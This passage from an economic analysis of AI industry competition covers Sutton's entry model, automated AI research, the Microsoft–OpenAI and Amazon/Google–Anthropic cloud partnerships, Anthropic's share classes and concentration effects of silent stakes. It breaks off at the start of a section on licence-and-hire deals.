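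Falling prices support Goldstein and Salib's claim that developers compete hard. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that quality-adjusted prices of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may not have fallen as much, because AI agents use far more tokens per task. Goldstein and Salib also note that OpenAI cut the price of its best model from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens in 2025, but its flagship of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8, though it is also much more capable.

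Price competition can also reduce the number of firms. *The Economics of Entry* (2001), a paper from the Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, adds a term φ to the formula for a fixed entry cost, so that

N = √(φS/σ)

Sutton starts from the case φ = 1, and a lower φ means tougher price competition. If firms with identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of production, φ is 0 and nobody earns back the sunk cost. Potential entrants foresee this, so only one firm enters. The low prices that Goldstein and Salib cite as evidence against monopoly could therefore discourage investors from paying for another frontier developer. They accept a version of this point, arguing that some market power may be necessary to reward innovation.

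Developers can avoid a price war by selling different products. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all been growing, and attributes the growth to three strategies: scale, an ecosystem of connected products and a premium service. The researchers warn that the three may not coexist as comfortably once growth slows and capital becomes scarcer.

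Sutton's result is weaker when customers want different products. If programmers, lawyers and teenagers wanted separate models, a developer that spent heavily on code would win only the programmers, and others could survive by serving everyone else. Economies of scope reduce this effect, because much of the money a developer spends on a general model improves it for all its users, so a large developer can compete in every specialised market at once. Frontier models are probably closer to Sutton's case than vehicles are, since a better lorry doesn't help people who want a small hatchback.

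### Whether automated AI research would widen a lead

AI systems that do AI research would change the cost of improving models. If every developer had equally good research systems, halving the cost of every improvement would leave the number of developers unchanged in a very large market, because both a and σ drop out of Sutton's formula. The developers would spend the savings on better models. Their number would fall only if the systems weakened diminishing returns, which means lowering γ. A fall in γ from 10 to 2 would cut the number of developers from about seven to fewer than three.

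The effect is larger if one developer has better research systems. If four developers have equal models and a quarter of sales each, and one makes its model 10 percent better, its share rises to 30 percent under the formula for market share. Its profit before sunk costs rises by 46 percent, while each rival's falls by 13 percent. Rivals that were barely covering their training costs would lose money, and the leader could spend its extra profit on chips for more research.

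In 2023, Vipra and Korinek considered what would happen if models could improve themselves, even incrementally. They wrote that technical change would become rapid and sustained, and that lasting advantages would go only to established companies that invested even more in research, production, distribution and marketing at the same time.

Erdil and Barnett expect a self-improvement loop to run short of experiments before it reaches a tenfold gain in efficiency. Suppose one developer nevertheless got the full tenfold gain, its rivals got none, and the gain was worth as much as ten times the compute. If doubling performance takes a hundredfold increase in compute, the leader's model would be about 40 percent better. Its share of sales in the example would rise to 43 percent, and each rival would have 19 percent. That could push one or two rivals out of the market, but the leader would still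 have competitors. The calculation would not apply if the loop had no such ceiling.

The record up to spring 2026 shows no widening lead. Since GPT-4 lost first place in early 2024, no model has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. But the index would not include a model that a developer kept for its own research, and it would be slow to show a change that began in the second half of 2026.

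Automated research could also help newcomers. Vipra and Korinek list the scarcity of staff among the barriers to reaching the frontier, and a company that could rent AI researchers would not have to hire human ones away from the leaders. But it would need a cloud provider willing to supply more chips for the AI researchers' experiments. Vipra and Korinek make a similar point about replacing scarce training data with simulated environments or generated text, which takes more computing power and so makes computing power a more important barrier to entry.

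## How a cloud partnership works, shown by Microsoft and OpenAI

In a cloud partnership, a large cloud provider gives an AI developer capital and computing capacity in return for some mix of shares, revenue, guaranteed spending and rights to its models. Developers need this support when their own sales cannot pay for frontier training. The number of developers stays the same, but the contract can determine where the developer trains, who sells its models and who else sees its methods.

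The most detailed public account of cloud partnership contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission ordered five companies to provide information on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The evidence runs to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the report often attributes a term only to "at least one" partnership, so it is not always clear whose contract contains it.

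### How the investment returns as revenue

A cloud provider buys a stake in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on the provider's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. By late 2024, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had committed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, although the exact size of that commitment was not public.

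An invented example shows why a provider might like this arrangement. Suppose it invests $10 billion, the developer commits to spend $8 billion of that on its cloud, and supplying the capacity costs the provider half of what it charges. If I is the investment, S the committed spending and c the cost of supplying a dollar's worth of cloud services, then

net outlay = I − S(1 − c) = 10 − 8 × 0.5 = $6 billion

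The provider gets a $10 billion stake for $6 billion and reports $8 billion of cloud revenue. If the developer fails after spending the money, the provider loses $6 billion instead of $10 billion. The developer gets $8 billion of computing capacity and $2 billion in cash, and pays for both with shares.

At least one of the providers claimed publicly that its investment and the cloud commitment were separate, because different teams negotiated them. The FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider put a large cloud commitment first in its list of strategic reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

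Circular spending doesn't necessarily harm anyone. A developer that needs the capacity anyway is paying for it with shares, as a startup might pay its first engineers. But circular spending makes the provider's cloud revenue a poor guide to demand, because some of that revenue is money the provider invested in the developer.

### What each side gets

Besides its stake, the provider may receive part of the developer's revenue, including revenue from the developer's own API. It may also gain influence without a vote. At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions.

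Some contracts also control how the developer sells its models. In at least one case, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those on its own API. It could not release a new model before its partner had it, or attract customers by keeping a better version for direct sale.

The provider also learns a lot from its partner. Multiple partnerships gave the provider access to core technology, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. Engineers from one company could work inside the other, which one respondent described as the main way of transferring know-how. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Another saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own model was competitive. Providers also saw confidential financial and usage data, which helped them decide what kind of data centres to build.

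In return, the developer gets computing capacity at a discount, help from the provider's engineers and a say in the design of new chips. It can also sell through the provider's platform to firms that already buy cloud services, without first building a large sales force.

### Three concerns and a partial dissent

The FTC staff raised three concerns about how these terms might affect competition. One was access to inputs, since a provider that owns part of one developer might restrict the capacity it sells to that developer's competitors. In 2023, one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods but could not commit to long contracts. This shows that chips were scarce and that customers with long contracts had an advantage, but not that the provider withheld capacity to protect its partner. The staff also asked whether the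 partnerships might concentrate in a few firms the small pool of engineers who can build large models.

Spending commitments, exclusivity terms and the technology itself also make it expensive to leave a cloud provider. Nvidia's software works only with Nvidia's chips and Amazon's only with Amazon's, so a developer that changes chips has to rewrite part of its code. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later, in December 2020.

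The staff also worried about sensitive information, because all three providers develop models that may compete with their partners' models. One company's internal document described the risk that a provider would clone its partner's research.

Two FTC commissioners objected to this part of the report. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publication because the description of the contracts was useful, but dissented from the chapter on possible effects. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and the staff wrote that analysing the effects on competition was beyond its scope. Ferguson advised readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He shared the underlying worry, however, and wrote that the commission must make sure large technology companies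 do not control AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat.

Ferguson had a point on the evidence available in January 2025. A contract that allows a provider to restrict a developer does not show that the provider has done so, and nobody had worked out what OpenAI or Anthropic would have become without the money. But the concern about switching costs was specific enough to test against later events, and OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft twice in the next 15 months.

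### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the for-profit arm of OpenAI, then a small research laboratory that had started as a nonprofit. *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, from the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, reports that Azure became the only cloud OpenAI could use and Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI, and in 2023 the two companies reaffirmed that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services.

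Microsoft controlled OpenAI's computing capacity and much of its sales, but OpenAI had one strong hold over Microsoft, a contract clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft could then keep the existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI on its own.

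In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, had left OpenAI's that March. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, and he returned to OpenAI within days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview during the crisis, quoted by the FTC staff, that Microsoft had the rights, staff, data and computing capacity to continue the work itself if OpenAI disappeared.

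OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman without Microsoft's consent, but it could not stop Microsoft from offering to rebuild the laboratory around him. Microsoft's leverage came from its data centres and its licence to OpenAI's technology rather than from board seats or votes. Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board but gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership.

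### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI's need for computing capacity eventually outgrew what Microsoft could supply. Altman complained about this, according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*, and OpenAI joined Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. By 2025 Microsoft no longer had exclusive rights to supply new capacity, only a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going to another supplier.

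OpenAI (2025) published the terms of a new agreement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025, after almost a year of difficult talks. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, worth about $135 billion. Without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5 percent.

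Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could now add suppliers freely. But OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times its 2025 revenue.

OpenAI gained less freedom in sales. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure remained the only cloud for its API, until AGI was reached. OpenAI could now develop products with other companies, but any API products had to run on Azure. American national security customers were an exception and could get API access on any cloud. The agreement also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which suggests that a cloud partnership can affect whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

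The AGI clause became weaker. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 even if AGI came earlier. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others, which made it easier for the company to become a separate frontier developer. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing capacity, but these were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

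Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came first. OpenAI's definition of this research includes models meant only for internal use. Microsoft, a competitor, therefore had rights to models that the public might never see. That could make it harder for OpenAI to keep a secret lead, but only Microsoft would share in it.

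### Amazon's investment

In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded the AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. AWS also became the only outside cloud provider that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for large businesses.

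Amazon was investing in OpenAI while Microsoft, its biggest cloud competitor, still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the day of the announcement, Microsoft said that none of its rights had changed. Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's stateless APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. Stateless requests made through the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure, and so would Frontier, even when Amazon sold it. Microsoft would also get a share of the revenue OpenAI earned through other clouds.

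In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing both companies for breach of its exclusive deal, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*.

The size of these commitments also changes how circular spending works. The FTC described developers spending a large portion of a provider's investment on that provider's cloud. OpenAI's new commitment to Amazon is at least twice what Amazon agreed to invest, and its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft is about 18 times what Microsoft had put in by late 2024, so most of the money will have to come from customers or other investors. The provider's investment therefore works more like a discount on a very long contract. If OpenAI's sales disappoint, the provider could be left with data centres built for a customer that cannot pay.

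### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again, and Microsoft published the main terms. The table compares them with the earlier terms.

| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying new computing capacity | Microsoft has right of first refusal | OpenAI may choose any supplier, but commits $250 billion to Azure | Azure stays the "primary" cloud |
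| Selling through the API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI | Any cloud, with new products normally first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with access to later models at risk after AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Reportedly 20 percent | Continues until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
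| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board decides alone | An independent panel must verify it | No effect on the revenue share |

The April terms removed Microsoft's control over where OpenAI sells. Azure had been the only public cloud that offered OpenAI's most capable models directly, and Microsoft's shares fell about 3 percent on the news. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so the new terms partly formalized existing practice. According to Windows Central, a leaked OpenAI memo described customer demand since the Amazon deal as "staggering". If that is accurate, Azure's exclusivity had reduced OpenAI's sales, though the company's own memo is not neutral evidence.

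Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling its models, so OpenAI lost some income. OpenAI still pays Microsoft, but a cap limits the total. The companies have not disclosed the cap, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will save OpenAI much before 2030. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) interprets the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by reaching AGI, but they now have a fixed end date.

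The published terms list a licence for models and products but do not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has rights to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

Microsoft has been reducing its dependence on OpenAI too. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that the company now plans to rely on a mix of its own and other companies' models. Its stake in Anthropic added $3.2 billion to its earnings in the second quarter of 2026.

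### How much OpenAI still pays Microsoft

OpenAI may not list its shares until 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026), so its finances are known mainly from leaks and its partners' filings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. About half of all costs went to Microsoft, as did about 81 percent of the cost of revenue (what a company spends to deliver its products). The writer Ed Zitron made these figures public, and the Financial Times verified them independently.

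Microsoft's filings make the leaked figures plausible. The leaked figures imply about $17 billion for 2025, half of $34 billion. Microsoft reported $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for its fiscal year from July 2025 to June 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft's figure should be higher because its fiscal year ended six months later and OpenAI's spending was growing quickly.

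In the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the amendment, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year. If the leaked figure of $10 billion for OpenAI's own revenue that quarter is right, OpenAI owed Microsoft as much as it earned from customers and relied on investors to pay its staff and other suppliers.

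Microsoft does not say how much of the $10 billion was revenue share and how much was for cloud services. If OpenAI pays 20 percent of its revenue, a figure neither company has confirmed, about $2 billion was revenue share and $8 billion was for cloud services. OpenAI's main tie to Microsoft would then be ordinary purchases of computing capacity, which the end of exclusivity does not reduce.

OpenAI may not have become more dependent on Microsoft even though its payments rose, because its spending with Amazon, Oracle and others may have risen faster, reducing Microsoft's share of its costs. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which accounted for almost 11 percent of its revenue that quarter and owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September, so Microsoft would lose heavily if OpenAI failed. Meanwhile, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell to 24 percent.

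The FTC staff's concern about switching costs was therefore partly right. OpenAI got out of its exclusivity terms, but it also committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft. It was able to get out because it had grown too large for one supplier and others wanted its business. Microsoft could accept the change because it still owned a large stake in OpenAI and would gain from OpenAI's sales on other clouds. A smaller developer would have much less to bargain with.

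OpenAI can now make its suppliers compete for its business, so none of them could easily stop it from training or selling a model. But it still has few suppliers, and it shares them with its closest competitor, Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon among the companies Anthropic has large contracts with. OpenAI also has deals with all three. If they all raised prices or kept more chips for their own models, both developers would be affected at once.

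## Large stakes without votes at Anthropic

Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI by supplying computers and licensing models, without a vote on the board. Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon and Google, which compete with each other as cloud providers. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon has 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. Both sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, and neither has an ordinary shareholder's vote.

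### Who owns Anthropic and who controls it

Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, so the buyer can vote. Just before the listing, Amazon expected to hold 33.9 percent of all Class N shares and Google 31.6 percent, Asianet Newsable reports. That implies about 43 percent of the company's shares have no vote.

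A single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. It belongs to a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders set up, and each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, or roughly 13 percent of the company. Amazon and Google each own slightly more. The founders keep their voting majority even if they sell shares or Anthropic issues more.

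The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects and removes most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Outside shareholders therefore cannot elect a single director against the wishes of the founders and the trust. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warns investors this structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from their holders) more difficult. It also means that neither cloud provider could take over Anthropic by buying its shares on the market.

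Amazon also has no board seat or board observer, NDTV Profit reports. In 2024, British regulators considered whether the partnership still gave Amazon influence over Anthropic, but the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* left the question open.

### How a 12 percent cap allows a 14.6 percent stake

Amazon holds convertible notes in Anthropic, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares on terms fixed in advance. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. Amazon's holding appears to break this limit, but the limit applies only to converting notes, and most of Amazon's shares came from another source.

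In June, Amazon's balance sheet included $92.5 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock and $97.9 billion of its convertible notes, according to INDmoney. Startups typically sell preferred stock to investors, and it usually turns into common stock when the company lists. Some of Amazon's earlier notes had already become preferred stock, according to Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Amazon converted preferred stock and some of its remaining notes at the listing, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* describes.

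Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Amazon's notes gave it a claim on 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. Amazon held 1.94 billion shares after the listing and would hold 3.48 billion, or 23.6 percent of the company, if it converted everything. The remaining notes would supply the extra 1.54 billion, so only about 0.3 billion of the shares Amazon held at the listing came from notes. The other 1.64 billion or so came from preferred stock.

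That preferred stock alone is about 12.3 percent of the 13.3 billion shares outstanding after the listing. If the cap applied to that total, Amazon could not have converted any notes. The agreement probably measures the 12 percent against a larger count that includes stock options and other shares Anthropic has not yet issued. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 12 percent of about 16 billion, and the $1.5 trillion valuation that Lichtenberg cites implies about 18 billion shares at $83 each. This inference is based on the share counts, not the agreement's wording.

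Amazon could have waived the cap for the listing but chose not to, so the cap is a weak limit on its stake. The cap also has little effect on how much Amazon gains or loses with Anthropic's share price, because the value of the remaining notes follows the price too. 23.6 percent is therefore a better measure of Amazon's incentives than 14.6 percent. Google has a similar limit of 14.99 percent, which it has not reached, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

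The notes were very profitable. Infobae gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. At the lower price, each $1,000 of notes converts into about 478 shares, worth nearly $40,000 at the listing price of $83. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon held $6.2 billion of notes in October, and its claim to 1.84 billion shares was worth about $153 billion at the listing price.

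### Money in both directions

Few companies could have paid for Anthropic's early growth. Weise (2026) reports in *Tech’s biggest companies will see a giant payday from Anthropic’s IPO* that, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, even Nvidia was not in a position to make a multibillion-dollar investment at the time. Anthropic's future was uncertain after an early investor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, saw his company collapse. Google invested in 2023, and Amazon followed that September with $1.25 billion. In return, Google gained a customer for its chips, and Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider.

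The table compares the stakes with the minimum amounts Anthropic has promised to spend. The figures come from the final prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports them, except for Google's ownership limit, which comes from Infobae.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Amount invested | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
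| Limit on ownership | 12 percent, for converting notes | 14.99 percent |
| Minimum spending by Anthropic | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |

Google's total includes $10 billion of shares bought in a private placement, a sale to selected investors alongside the listing. Amazon's total is less certain. NDTV Profit gives $13 billion, based on Anthropic's October filing, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports $18 billion, based on Amazon's quarterly accounts. The $5 billion difference may be one of three instalments, totalling up to $15 billion, that Amazon has agreed to pay as Anthropic's computing capacity reaches set levels.

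Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out those targets in the published contracts, along with chip prices and the capacity levels that release Amazon's money, so outsiders cannot tell how easily Anthropic could miss out on a payment from either backer.

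Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion with the two providers, about four and a half times what they have invested in it. Most of that money must come from customers or other investors, as with OpenAI's commitments. Anthropic owes it regardless of how much capacity it uses. It must pay Amazon for any shortfall against the minimum, and it can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it. Spread evenly, the two minimums come to about $27.5 billion a year, or 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

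Amazon and Google account for only about a quarter of Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Microsoft is another large supplier. A headline linked from Rijo's site puts the compute contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion combined. That leaves about $38 billion for Microsoft if the minimums for the other two were the same in October.

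SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic also pays SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers. That is $15 billion a year, more than the average annual minimum for Amazon. SpaceX also develops models that compete with Claude. The chip company Broadcom will finance Anthropic by accepting up to $42 billion of notes as payment for rented chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash. This gives Anthropic more time to pay, but it also makes another supplier a lender.

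### Sales through the cloud providers

When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud provider bills the customer and passes the money on to Anthropic after deducting a fee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through these marketplaces:

| Period | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
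| 2023 | 11 percent |
| 2024 | 32 percent |
| 2025 | 47 percent |
| January to September 2026 | 44 percent |

The share was still 48 percent in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion. A nine-month figure of 44 percent implies it fell to about 40 percent in the third quarter. This is only one quarter, but it suggests Anthropic's direct sales are now growing faster than its sales through cloud providers.

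Anthropic's fees to the cloud providers that sell its models rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. Sales through the providers' marketplaces came to about $7.8 billion in that half. If all the fees came from those sales, the providers kept at least a third of what customers paid.

### The conflicts Anthropic discloses

Anthropic writes in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" and warns that the providers may prioritize their own needs or other customers, including competing developers in which they have invested, when allocating computing capacity. Amazon has invested in OpenAI, and Microsoft owns a large stake in it.

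Anthropic also warns that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may learn things about its operations that help them build competing products. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes created the deep conflicts that had worried regulators.

These warnings show which powers Anthropic's lawyers think the providers have. The FTC staff found similar powers in contracts that ran only to 2024. The warnings are not evidence that a provider has withheld chips or misused information, because companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

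Outsiders can check only some of these relationships. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named only four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. Even so, Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

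### What a silent stake adds to concentration

The ordinary HHI treats Google and Anthropic as completely separate companies. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop worked out how to adjust the index when one competitor owns part of another. Their simplest case is a silent stake, which gives its owner a share of the other firm's profit but no say in its decisions.

Suppose firms compete as in Sutton's simple case, in which they sell the same product and each chooses its output. Let s₁ and s₂ be the market shares of two of them, p the price and c₁ the first firm's cost per unit. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Without a stake, the first firm sells until its profit margin is

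(p − c₁)/p = s₁/ε

A firm with a larger share keeps a higher margin, because a fall in the price costs it more. Now let the first firm own a fraction β of the second. A lower price also reduces the second firm's profit, and the first firm bears β of that loss. It therefore sells less, and its margin rises to

(p − c₁)/p = (s₁ + βs₂)/ε

The second firm owns nothing in the first, so its margin is still s₂/ε. Weighting each firm's margin by its market share and adding them up gives

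average margin = (s₁² + s₂² + the other firms' squared shares + βs₁s₂)/ε

The squares are the ordinary HHI, so the silent stake adds β·s₁·s₂. A full merger would add 2·s₁·s₂.

Take invented market shares of 25 percent for Google and 30 percent for Anthropic, with Google's actual stake of 13.4 percent:

silent stake: 0.134 × 25 × 30 ≈ 100 points

merger: 2 × 25 × 30 = 1,500 points

By this measure, the stake reduces competition about one fifteenth as much as a merger would, because Google recovers little of what it loses when a customer leaves. If Google raises the price of Gemini and a customer switches to Claude, Google receives only 13.4 cents of each dollar of profit Anthropic makes from the switch. If it owned all of Anthropic, it would receive the whole dollar.

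Amazon has the larger stake, but its models probably have a much smaller market share. If that share were 2 percent, the stake would add only about 9 points, or 14 if Amazon converted all its notes.

### Supply, information and bargaining

The formula covers only the profit that reaches Google through its shares, but Google also earns money as Anthropic's supplier. Suppose, as an invented example, that a customer switches from Gemini and spends $100 on Claude through Google's cloud. Google keeps a $30 fee and charges Anthropic another $30 for chips that cost Google $15 to provide. Anthropic makes a profit of $40, and Google's share of that is $5.36. Google earns $45 from the fee and the chips, more than eight times as much. Even without shares in Anthropic, Google would lose much less than usual when a customer left Gemini for Claude.

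The spending commitments reduce this effect. Until Anthropic uses more than its minimum, it owes Google the same amount whether or not the customer switches, so the switch brings Google no extra money for chips. The commitments also give Anthropic a reason to compete harder. Because it has to pay for the capacity anyway, serving another customer costs it little, so it can profit from a lower price.

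Information could instead weaken competition. If Google can see what Anthropic charges on its platform, it can match a discount quickly, which gives Anthropic less reason to offer one. O'Brien and Salop's formula has no term for what the firms know about each other.

It also has no term for bargaining over future supply. A provider short of chips could give them to its own models first, though owning shares makes this more expensive. If a shortage cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Google would lose about $15 billion on its stake and Amazon about $29 billion, counting its unconverted notes. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about $3.49 trillion just before the listing. It would recover the loss if weakening Claude raised the value of its own business by less than half a percent. The stake is therefore a small deterrent compared with what Google might gain from winning the market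 for AI.

### Whether two rival backers protect Anthropic

Anthropic took money from two of the three largest cloud providers and sells through all three. Having two rival backers has kept it from depending on a single exclusive partner. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said OpenAI's Sam Altman had told him that Salesforce could not invest because of OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. Weise reports that Salesforce then invested in Anthropic instead. Benioff's account is second-hand, but it shows how one backer might block a competitor's investment.

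The rivalry also gives each backer a reason to keep the other from gaining control. Anthropic is one of Amazon's largest customers and helps it improve the chips Amazon hopes will compete with Nvidia's. Amazon could lose that business and help if Google gained control of Anthropic. The founders' majority and the trust make a takeover unlikely, but if the founders ever wanted to sell, Amazon would have reason to outbid Google or offer Anthropic better terms for staying independent.

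But the two backers also share interests. Both earn more if Anthropic pays more for computing capacity, and both benefit when customers buy Claude through a cloud marketplace instead of directly. They could act on those interests without any agreement between them. Competition between them also helps Anthropic less during a long contract than before it signs one. Until 2033, Anthropic can threaten to take additional business away from Google, but not the $121.3 billion it already owes. Microsoft, SpaceX and Broadcom provide some protection as other sources of chips, but Microsoft and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic.

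The commitments could also make it harder for Anthropic to set its own pace. It has added six weeks of safety work before training each new model, and its minimum payments to Amazon and Google over six weeks come to about $3.2 billion. Anthropic could use some of the idle capacity for customers or safety research, so a delay would not waste the whole amount. But if a longer pause also slowed sales, Anthropic would have less revenue to cover the same payments.

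Anthropic's public listing gave it another source of money, raising $81.3 billion. Together with the $26 billion private placement, this covers less than a quarter of the $451 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on its commitments by the end of 2030. All seven buyers in the private placement were technology companies that also supply Anthropic, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

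## Licence-and-hire deals in place of takeovers

Large technology companies have hired the founders and some or most of the researchers of several smaller AI startups. They paid each startup for a licence to its technology but did not buy the company, leaving it to the remaining staff. American lawyers call this kind of deal a reverse acquihire, because in an ordinary acquihire a company buys a startup mainly to get its staff. Amazon, by contrast, owns a large share of Anthropic but does not employ its researchers. A licence-and-hire deal leaves the number of companies unchanged, but it can reduce the number able to train a competitive model.

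### The contracts

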